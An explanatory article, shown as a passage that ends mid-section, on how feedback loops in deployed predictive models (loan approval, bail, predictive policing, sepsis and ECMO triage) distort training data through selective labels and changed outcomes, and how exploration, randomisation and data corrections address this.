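# Feedback loops in predictive models used for decisions, and how randomisation and online updating correct them

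## What is a feedback loop in a deployed predictive model?

A predictive model is a formula that uses the known facts of a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay. Banks, hospitals, tax offices and websites use such models to make decisions. A feedback loop exists when decisions based on a model's output change the data later used to train or test it. The usual methods of machine learning assume that no such loop exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that the standard theory treats the process that generates the data as fixed, whatever the model predicts.

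That assumption is sometimes right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a synthesis of 84 works on the subject, gives the example of a hurricane forecast, which can save many lives without affecting the storm. But a bank's forecast of default can affect whether the borrower defaults, because the bank also sets the terms of the loan.

### One loan application, from record to record

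A bank that makes small loans to households can build a predictive model from records of its past loans. Each record contains features, which are facts available at the time of application (income, debts, credit score), and a label, which is the outcome the bank wants to predict (here, whether the borrower repaid). The training distribution is how common each kind of applicant is in these records and how often each kind repaid. An algorithm searches for the function that best fits the records, and that function is the model.

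A new applicant arrives and the model gives a score of 0.74, an estimated 74% chance of repayment. The bank can trust this estimate only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 74% of applicants who score about 0.74 repay. The bank also needs a decision policy, a rule that turns predictions into actions. It uses the most common kind, a threshold, approving applicants who score 0.80 or above and refusing the rest, so it refuses this one. The next applicant scores 0.85, gets the loan, and over two years either repays it or defaults. The bank adds that person's features and label (whether they repaid) to its records. For the refused applicant, it has features but no label, because there was no loan to repay. At the end of the year, the bank fits a new model to the enlarged records and the cycle starts again.

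Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, draw this cycle as a chain of blocks, which makes it easier to see where the loop closes. Scoring alone does not close it. If the bank computed every score, locked the scores in a drawer and lent to everybody, its next training set would look just as it would have looked with no model at all. The model reaches its own future data at the step where the threshold turns a score into an action. (Where an organisation publishes its predictions, publishing is itself the action: drivers who hear that a road is clear will switch to it and fill it.)

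The bank could also lend to a few applicants below 0.80 to find out how they do. This is called exploration, which means making some decisions partly to learn from the result and not only because they look best now. A bank with a strict threshold does no exploration. It refuses every applicant scored at 0.79, so it never learns whether that score was accurate.

### Three channels from the decision to the data

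The action can alter the next training set in three ways, and a single decision may work through all of them.

A decision based on a model's prediction can determine which outcomes are recorded, and researchers call the result selective labels. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. In medicine, a diagnostic test often determines who gets the biopsy that would show whether the test was right. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) trace this difficulty to 1983 work on "verification bias". Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that a bank that blocks a suspicious account application never finds out whether the applicant was a fraudster.

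The action can also change the outcome. A borrower whom the model marks as risky gets a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a case in which a model puts a patient's chance of survival at 9% and the hospital reserves its heart-lung machine for patients above 10%. The patient dies without the machine, and the death goes into the data for the next model. Both loops are self-fulfilling, because the prediction helps to bring about what it predicts. Other loops are self-negating. If a high score for readmission leads a hospital to book an early follow-up visit, and the visit keeps the patient well, the prediction turns out false because the hospital acted on it. Fraud detection is also self-negating, because a blocked fraud never takes place, and a correct warning then looks the same in the records as a false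 alarm.

Finally, people may respond to the model by changing their behaviour or the features it uses. A loan applicant opens several lines of credit to look more creditworthy without being better able to repay. A patient who knows that "high-risk" patients receive extra care exaggerates symptoms in the discharge interview. Fraudsters drop the habits that identified them in the training data.

It helps to distinguish these channels because they damage the data differently. With selective labels, some outcomes are missing from the records, though the world may not have changed. With changed outcomes, the label is recorded, but it reflects both the case and the treatment it received. With changed behaviour, the population itself is different, so even a complete set of old labels would be out of date.

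Pagan and colleagues divide feedback loops more finely, into five types, each named after the part of the cycle that the decision alters. Fybish and Susnjak use the same five types, all of which can occur in lending.

| Type of loop | What the decision alters | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up as a case | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A loan, or its refusal, changes how creditworthy someone is |
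| Feature | The measured characteristics | A repaid loan raises the credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Only approved loans supply a repayment record |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate leads to default |

The model loop corresponds to selective labels and the outcome loop to changed outcomes. The other three loops cover what happens to people over time, whether or not they choose it. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically. They acknowledge that individual and feature loops are then hard to distinguish, because many researchers assume that applicants improve their real qualifications when they mean only that the applicants look better on paper.

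Feedback loops are not always harmful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system, a program that chooses which items to show to users, with 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to join the larger group. The group with less initial interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In another version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and clicks on its recommendations gradually corrected almost all of the error. These are toy models whose results follow from their assumptions, but they show that a feedback loop can either increase or reduce a bias. The common labels "positive" and "negative" are ambiguous, because in engineering a positive loop is one that amplifies its input, while other writers call a loop positive if they like its results.

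### Ordinary drift and policy-induced drift

Data also change for reasons that have nothing to do with any model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists some from medicine: populations age, new treatments arrive, and hospitals alter the way they measure and register things. The general term for such change is drift. If X stands for the features and Y for the label, the distribution of the records splits into two factors,

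P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X),

and either can move. When the population changes, P(X) moves, which the literature calls covariate shift. When the link between features and outcome changes, P(Y | X) moves, and the usual name is concept shift. An ageing town gives a hospital the first of these, and a better drug gives it the second.

Policy-induced drift is a change in the recorded data that the decision policy itself causes, and it takes the same two forms. In Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a triage system changes P(X) by altering which patients arrive, and a follow-up visit changes P(Y | X) by preventing a readmission. Selective labels can also change the records when nothing outside them has changed. If the bank raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, next year's borrowers will look safer than last year's, even though the same people applied.

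So the form of a shift doesn't show what caused it. Suppose that 30% of a hospital's high-risk patients came back within a month last year and 20% do so this year. A new drug may be working, or the staff, prompted by the scores, may have booked follow-up visits for these patients. Both explanations produce the same two tables of numbers, so no statistical comparison of the tables can distinguish them. The hospital needs to know which is right, because if the drug is the cause, these patients are at lower risk, but if the visits are the cause, their risk without a visit may be as high as ever.

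Engineers face a version of this problem even without feedback. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a changed population or a fault in the software that prepares the features can produce the same shift, and that detecting the shift does not reveal its effect on the model. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that practitioners spot shifts easily but struggle to tell technical failures from harmless change, and that some teams ask analysts who know the business for an explanation.

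Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested ways to isolate the model's own contribution to drift. To compare with their own method, they ran two standard drift detectors on simulated streams of cases in which predictions attracted more cases of the same kind. One detector monitors the data. When paired with a model that was driving the loop, it detected the drift in all but the weakest loops, but it would have reacted the same way to drift that the model had not caused. The other detector monitors the model's error rate. It missed the drift every time, because a loop need not raise the error and can even lower it.

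The new method, CheckerBoard, works like a controlled experiment. For some incoming cases, it replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. Cases in one band of a feature get one prediction, cases in the next band get the other, and the bands swap predictions after a set number of cases. If predictions influence what comes next, the number of cases in each band should rise and fall in time with the swaps. Outside events are unlikely to follow the same rhythm, although a slow drift from one band to the next can still mislead the test. In simulations of self-negating loops, the method detected strong loops in 94 to 100% of runs and a loop ten times weaker in half of runs. Across all the experiments, it raised false alarms in at most a fifth of the runs that had no loop.

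These results come from artificial loops, since Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset in which anyone had established this kind of drift. The method failed completely on card-fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. It also requires somebody to deliberately give wrong predictions to real cases, which may be unethical or impossible. Once a model has pushed the data into a steady state, the drift stops and a monitor has no change to detect, even though the loop is still there.

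### From the self-fulfilling prophecy to technical debt

The problem is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would itself cause economic activity and so change the outcome it predicted. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps.

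The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in a paper titled *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. He thought this pattern was unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. He also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction prevents itself from coming true. He was most troubled that a false belief can seem to be confirmed by the outcome it caused, since the prophet can cite the failed bank as proof of having been right.

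Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this misreading part of the definition. The belief must cause the behaviour that makes it true, and at least some of the people involved must think that the belief merely reflected the facts. An analyst who sees high-interest borrowers default and concludes that the risk model was accurate may be making that mistake. For Biggs, the strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only the belief. In one well-known design, researchers pick pupils at random, tell the teacher that these children have unusual promise, and compare their results with their classmates' at the end of the year. CheckerBoard applies the same reasoning to a stream of data.

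The formal theory of feedback loops in machine learning, called performative prediction, only dates from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, had already described the practical problem. It listed feedback loops among the field's "technical debts", a software engineering term for the extra work that results later from building something quickly. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, if one program picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them, changing either program affects what people click on in both. The two systems can even belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's stock-market model may affect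 the trades another firm's model makes.

Sculley and colleagues warned that such loops make it hard to predict a model's behaviour before its release, and that they are hardest to notice when they build up gradually, as may happen when a team rarely updates its model. For direct loops, they considered bandit algorithms, which choose actions partly to learn from them, the correct solution in theory. But they doubted that these algorithms could handle the number of possible actions in real systems, and suggested the simpler measures of adding some randomness to the decisions or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence.

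## How do a model's decisions hide its own mistakes?

A lender can make a mistake by lending to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. Its records show the default, so the next model can learn from it, but they show the wrong refusal only as an application with no outcome, exactly like a correct refusal. Selective labels therefore remove the outcomes that would have exposed wrong refusals, as well as shrinking the data.

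*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty named in its title, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. If a model recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, nobody can check the recommendation, so the court can't just count the model's errors and compare them with the judge's. The problem therefore affects testing as much as training. As D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and treats those the model rates riskiest as jailed until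 the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of the rest failed to appear with how many of the defendants released by the stricter judge did.

### What a lender's records contain

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, express the distribution of a lender's records as a product of three terms. If x stands for an applicant's features, y for whether the applicant repays, and π for the decision policy, then

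P_π(x, y) ∝ P(y | x) · π(approve | x) · P(x).

The last term, P(x), is the share of applicants who are of kind x. The middle term is the chance that the policy approves such an applicant, which is either 1 or 0 under a strict threshold. P(y | x) is how often such applicants repay if they get a loan. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the product by the overall approval rate makes the probabilities add up to one.

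Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans. Of these, 500 belong to a group that repays 95% of the time, 300 to a group that repays 85% of the time, and 200 to a group that repays 60% of the time. If the bank lent to everyone, about 850 people would repay. If it approves only the first group, its records will show 500 loans and about 475 repayments. Those records are accurate, and they give the true repayment rate for the people approved. But for the other 500, the middle term is zero, so the whole product is zero whatever P(y | x) may be. The records would be the same whether the true repayment rate of a rejected group was 85% or 5%.

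This account assumes that the decision depends only on the recorded features. A loan officer who interviews applicants may approve those who seem reliable without recording why. Approved applicants may then repay more often than refused applicants with identical records would have, making the recorded repayment rate too high even for the kinds of applicant that the bank approves.

Statistical corrections for missing data usually require overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each action being compared. In lending, every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption. If every loan officer considers a certain kind of applicant an obvious refusal, the labelled cases include no applicants of that kind.

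### A group refused for good

Suppose a bank gains 0.2 units on each repaid loan and loses 0.8 on each default, so it breaks even at 80% repayment. The bank estimates a repayment rate for each group of similar applicants and lends to a group only if the estimate is at least 80%.

One group has a true repayment rate of 85%, so lending to it would earn 0.05 per loan on average. The bank makes 20 loans to the group, and 15 borrowers repay. Its estimate is now 75%, so it stops lending to the group. It then receives no new outcomes from the group, so the estimate stays at 75% no matter how many loans it makes to other people.

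If a group's true repayment rate is 85%, the bank should expect 17 repayments in 20, but it will see 15 or fewer about 17% of the time. If it deals with 100 such groups, it will wrongly shut out about 17 of them after the first 20 loans. The rest still get loans, but the bank will also shut out any group whose running average later falls below 80%.

The bank should refuse a group whose true repayment rate is 75%. But suppose that 17 of the group's first 20 borrowers repay, giving an estimate of 85%. The bank keeps lending, and about 75 of the next 100 borrowers repay. That brings the total to 92 repayments in 120 loans, or 77%, so the bank stops. The error cost about 5 units over those 100 loans and then ended. Wrongly refusing the good group costs the same amount for every 100 applicants, indefinitely, and the bank's accounts don't show the loss.

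So the bank finds out when it has wrongly approved a loan, but not when it has wrongly refused one. Even if its first estimates are as often too high as too low, the ones that stay wrong will mostly be too low. The bank can't detect this by comparing predictions with outcomes, because it only has outcomes for the groups it lends to, and those are the groups whose estimates keep improving.

Mistakes can stay hidden when people are not checked, as well as when applications are refused. A tax office learns the truth only about the people it audits, so it doesn't find the cheats it rated as honest. Similarly, a hospital misses illnesses in patients whom nobody tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which deals with models that detect acute heart conditions, notes that the choice of whom to test depends on the patient, the doctor's judgement and the resources available.

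Some organisations make matters worse by recording the model's own prediction as the missing outcome. Pombal and colleagues describe a common practice in fraud detection, in which a bank labels the applications it blocks as confirmed fraud when training the next model. They simulated this with more than 500,000 real bank account applications. The simulated bank aimed to block at most 5% of honest applicants, and the rate measured on its validation data, which included the false labels, stayed at 5%. By the last of four rounds, the true rate for older applicants had risen from 8% to 30%. The researchers could measure this because they had the original labels, which a real bank would not have for the applications it blocked.

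Fairness checks can fail in the same way. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that if a lender calculates this from approved applicants alone, the approval rate is 100% in every group, so the gap between groups is always zero, however unfair the policy may be. The paper also proves that, for two other fairness standards, a gap of zero among approved applicants does not guarantee a gap of zero in the whole population.

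*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) provides evidence from real decisions that the missing outcomes matter. It used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the outcomes that courts never observed. The corrected algorithms were more accurate and no longer discriminated between Black and white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct.

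### Why more retraining may not help

Kilbertus and colleagues proved that a bank can gather more data and retrain often, yet never correct its model's mistakes, if it uses only deterministic rules, which always give the same decision to the same kind of applicant.

They score a policy by its average profit per applicant,

u(π) = E[π(approve | x) · (P(repay | x) − c)],

where c is the break-even rate. A bank that knew every true repayment rate would do best with a plain threshold, approving whenever P(repay | x) is at least c. The best rule is therefore itself deterministic, and the difficulty is in finding it from a poor start.

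Suppose the bank's first rule refuses a set of applicants, V, who would be profitable. The bank then looks for the rule that would have earned the most on its records. Nobody from V is in those records, so a rule gets the same score whether it approves V or refuses it. A rule that keeps refusing V can therefore tie for the highest score, even though it would earn less than the same rule with V approved. Collecting more records under the old rule can't break the tie, because none of them will come from V.

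The bank might still choose the better of the tied rules by luck, so Kilbertus and colleagues also studied many rounds of retraining. They call an update non-exploring if it approves nobody whom the previous rule would have refused. A bank that starts out too strict can reach the best rule only through an exploring update. If the chance of an exploring update in round t is at most δ_t, the chance that the bank has found the best rule after many rounds is at most the sum of the δ_t, which is zero if every δ_t is zero.

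Some common algorithms change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data, so their updates are non-exploring when there are no such errors. This happens to a very cautious lender whose borrowers all repay, because its records contain no errors that would change its rule. Few lenders meet this condition, because most see some defaults. Many models also extrapolate, so a formula fitted to credit scores above 700 also gives a prediction for 650. The theorem shows that retraining can get stuck. How often that happens depends on how well the model extrapolates.

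Kilbertus and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on the real distribution of FICO scores, the most familiar US credit scores. A new bank with a break-even repayment rate of 70% starts by lending to everyone above a chosen score. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to the repayments and uses the result to set a new lending rule. With lenient starting thresholds, the new rule could be close to the best possible. With cautious starting thresholds of 650 or more, it was practically useless, and extra data did not help.

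They also compared strict rules with exploring policies, which give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. When the bank learns from the results, it weights each outcome by one divided by its propensity, the probability with which the policy chose the action it took, so that rarely approved kinds of applicant count for more. In one artificial population, applicants in two separate ranges of scores were worth approving. The strict rules ended up approving only the higher range, while the exploring policies found the best single threshold.

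Another test simulated parole decisions using real arrest records of offenders in Broward County, Florida. The strict rule was slightly ahead at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. From about the hundredth of 200 rounds, they were also ahead on the total gained so far, even after subtracting the losses from their experiments. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the records probably suffer from selective labels themselves.

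### When patrols produce the crime records

In the lending example, the error stays the same size, but an error can grow if each decision determines how much data a group or place supplies to the next model. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to choose where to send patrols. Police record some crimes because residents report them and others because an officer saw them. Crimes of the second kind can enter the records only where patrols go.

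*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in neighbourhood A, and black balls for those in neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

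Suppose first that crime is equally common in both places. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a random value, whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. The police could end up sending 90% of patrols to one of two identical neighbourhoods, with a long record of discovered crime to support the choice.

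Now let an officer have a 10% chance of discovering a crime on each visit to A and an 11% chance on each visit to B. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B are these chances, the expected share of new balls that go to B is

λ_B n_B / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B).

B's correct share is 11/21, or 52.4%. When the urn is evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are black. But once 52.4% of the balls in the urn are black, 52.4% of patrols go to B, and the share of new balls that are black rises to 54.8%. The ratio of black to red among new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so the urn's share of black balls keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100%.

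That result describes the long-run limit, and patrols shift towards it extremely slowly when the rates are this close. The same formula implies that a large, evenly split record would typically have to grow more than a billionfold before B received 90% of patrols. The shift is faster if the rates differ more, or if the software discards old records so that each new crime counts for more.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the record whether or not an officer is there. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for records that mix reported and discovered crimes. If the two kinds have equal weight and both follow the true crime rates, the formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, when the correct share is 52.4%. The error remains but is far from runaway. This result depends on residents in both places reporting crime in proportion to how much occurs.

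Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the feedback loop by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police delete 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. A then contributes new records at a rate of 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1, and B at a rate of 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9, where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The patrol shares cancel, so the ratio of new records equals the ratio of the crime rates. The police can apply this correction to the data without changing the software. Reported crimes need separate treatment because they don't depend on patrols.

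Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations with estimated rates of drug use for parts of Oakland, California. They paired the district with the most recorded incidents with either the second-ranked district or one chosen at random. The top district should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second. With discovered crimes only, the uncorrected urn sent it all the patrols in both cases, while the corrected urn settled near the right shares. They repeated the test with the published algorithm of PredPol, a widely used commercial system. Its predictions varied wildly from run to run without the correction. They were still noisy with it, but varied around the right values. The correction may no longer work if the chance of discovering a crime does not match the true crime rate.

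### The evidence from Oakland and Los Angeles

These simulations built on *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac studied where PredPol's algorithm would send police looking for drug crime in Oakland. To estimate where drug use occurred, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's census figures. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

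Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. The predictions did not alter the records, so this part of the study involved no feedback. The algorithm reproduced a bias already in the records.

The simulation of the feedback loop assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them. Feeding these extra crimes back into the algorithm steadily widened the gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other places. Because the 20% was assumed rather than measured, the simulation can't show how fast a real loop would grow.

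Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports, that it does not predict drug crime, and that people often take drugs away from home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the Oakland data did include reports that led to no arrest. She also pointed out that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use. If police find more crime where the software sends them, even a representative set of records will become unrepresentative.

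Lum and Isaac had no predictions from a system in use. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined such predictions and found, for example, that PredPol directed patrols in Haverhill, Massachusetts, to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population. The data show where the predictions fell, but not whether feedback caused this pattern. Such independent studies are rare because, as The Markup notes, the companies have not released their raw data.

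The main counter-evidence is a randomised trial in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm was the same kind that Lum and Isaac later tested, but it predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

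The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, and neither did total arrests in each division. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but recorded crime rose by about as much or more.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's map | Arrests per recorded crime, analyst's map | Arrests per recorded crime, algorithm's map |
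|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm found places with more crime and did not make arrests more biased. This is the strongest field evidence on that question, because chance alone decided which map officers used. But the numbers inside the boxes are small. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, a difference that could be due to chance. Arrest data also leave out stops and searches. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't show whether existing practice was already biased, because it compared the algorithm with that practice.

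The trial provides less evidence about feedback. The algorithm used crimes reported mainly by the public, the kind of data least exposed to the loop. The two kinds of day were also mixed within each division, so whatever officers recorded on an algorithm day was available for both maps afterwards. A loop that built up over months could therefore have affected both alike. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

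*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes similar care over data in a controlled field experiment in Pittsburgh, where the researchers chose serious offences whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby.

Crime reports from the public can be biased even when patrols don't influence them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 simulation by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues that used survey figures on crime and reporting in Bogotá. Districts where victims seldom went to the police received too few predicted hot spots, whatever their true level of crime. These districts resemble the refused borrowers, because the crimes that would correct their estimates are never recorded.

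Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with traditional hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. Using real crime records, they simulated 300 days of patrols under eight combinations of conditions and gave each officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting a crime there. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight simulations and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But its bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last beyond the 300 days. In some simulations the drift was towards too many police in white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result, because a feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance the early records contain.

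The runaway loop has so far appeared only in mathematics and simulations, while the field studies have measured arrests or the location of predictions. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), a review of research on feedback between people and algorithms, finds the same gap across that research, where real data has mostly been used to check theoretical models of a loop. To observe a loop directly, researchers would need records of each round of predictions, what people did in response, and how the developers then retrained the model.

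## Why does retraining on new data introduce a new bias?

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A hospital can record what happens to every patient, but its decisions still affect the data. Suppose it uses a model to warn of septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Staff give extra treatment to the patients the model flags, so the recorded outcomes depend on that treatment as well as on the illness. A new model fitted to these records estimates the risk that remained after staff had responded to the warnings. This is lower than the risk the same patients would face without a warning, and a hospital that confuses the two may stop treating people who need it.

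### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* uses sepsis to illustrate a self-negating prediction, which many medical writers call self-defeating. A model forecasts which patients on a general ward will have low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a high score with intravenous fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, and the forecast looks like a false alarm.

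Suppose that 100 patients each get a score of 0.5, and that 50 of them would go into shock without extra treatment. The treatment prevents 40 of these cases, so the hospital records only 10. The model therefore appears to overestimate risk fivefold, and retraining on these records lowers the score to 0.1. The next patient with the same symptoms gets a score too low to prompt treatment, although their risk without treatment is still 50%.

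The same article's self-fulfilling example concerns ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), a heart-lung machine. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant only a 9% chance of survival, so the hospital doesn't put them on the machine, and they die. The retrained model then puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the hospital won't discover that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receives it.

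In the sepsis example, retraining reverses a correct prediction about untreated patients. In the ECMO example, it strengthens a prediction that should have been questioned. Both errors occur because the new model attributes the results of the hospital's decisions to the patients themselves.

### What the second model estimates

Naive retraining means refitting a model on data gathered while an earlier model guided decisions, without correcting for that model's influence. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) worked out what happens when an organisation does this repeatedly.

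Let X stand for the features recorded when a patient gets a score, and let Y be 1 if the bad outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Developers train the first model on records from before any score was in use, so it estimates

ρ₀(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, with no score in use).

They train the second model on records from the next period, so it estimates

ρ₁(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, with ρ₀ in use).

These are different quantities, and collecting more data only makes the estimate of the second quantity more precise. The second model's forecasts would be correct if staff kept acting on the first model's scores. But when the hospital replaces the first model with the second, staff act on different scores and the risk changes again.

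For one kind of patient, let h(s) be the risk that the hospital observes when it gives staff the score s. If each new model fits the latest records perfectly and nothing else changes, the scores follow the recursion

ρₙ₊₁ = h(ρₙ).

Liley and colleagues study the case in which staff do more for patients with higher scores, and this lowers the patients' risk. The function h is then decreasing, because a higher score leads to a lower observed risk. They prove that the scores either settle on one value or tend towards alternating between two.

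This happens because applying a decreasing function twice preserves order. If the third score is lower than the first, the fifth can't be higher than the third, and the same holds for each later odd-numbered score. Since scores stay between 0 and 1, the odd-numbered scores must approach a limit, and so must the even-numbered ones. If the two limits are equal, the scores settle at that value, and otherwise they end up alternating between values close to the two limits.

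Which of these happens depends on how strongly the observed risk responds to the score. The scores are certain to settle if any change in the score changes the observed risk by at most a fixed fraction of that amount, such as half. The theory of performative prediction extends this condition to models of whole populations.

### Scores that settle and scores that alternate

Suppose that patients of one kind have a 50% risk without treatment, and that staff do more for them as their score rises, so that

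observed risk = 0.5 − 0.4 × score.

| Model | Score it gives | Risk observed while it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.38 | 0.348 |
| Fourth | 0.348 | 0.361 |
| Limit | 0.357 | 0.357 |

Each model's score is the risk observed under the previous model. The scores alternate above and below 0.357 and converge on it, with each score 0.4 times as far away as the last. At 0.357, the score equals the risk it produces, so retraining no longer changes it. A model with this score is stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Its predictions match the records exactly, but the risk without treatment is still 0.5.

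The patients are also worse off than they were under the first model. Its forecast of 50% looked much too high, but it prompted enough treatment to bring the observed risk down to 30%. The stable model leaves the risk at 35.7%, which means 57 more bad outcomes for every 1,000 patients. (A hospital with few staff might use the time it saves to help other patients, so the loss to the hospital as a whole could be smaller.)

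Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting models can lead to worse performance. For example, under the same formula, the second model fits its training data perfectly with a score of 0.3, but the risk rises to 0.38 once the model is in use, an error of 0.08. A cruder method might have fitted the data badly and given a score of 0.35. The observed risk would then have been 0.36, an error of only 0.01.

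The alternating case arises easily when the hospital uses a threshold. Suppose it treats everyone who scores 0.3 or more, and treatment lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.1. The first model gives a score of 0.5, so the hospital treats these patients and observes a risk of 0.1. The second model, trained on that period, gives 0.1, so the hospital stops treating them and the risk returns to 0.5. The third model gives 0.5, and the cycle continues. Each model is accurate for the period it was trained on but wrong once the hospital uses it.

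If each period has 1,000 such patients, the hospital sees 100 bad outcomes in one period and 500 in the next. Keeping the first model would have resulted in 100 every period. Training each new model on data from all past periods does not solve the problem. The average rate of bad outcomes across treated and untreated periods stays close to the 0.3 threshold, so the hospital still treats these patients only about half the time.

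A self-fulfilling loop behaves differently because h is increasing. A higher predicted chance of survival leads to more treatment, and so to higher survival. The scores then move in only one direction, as in the ECMO example, where predicted survival fell from 9% to 0% and could not rise again.

### A simulation with 130,000 hospital admissions

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) tested naive retraining on records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023.

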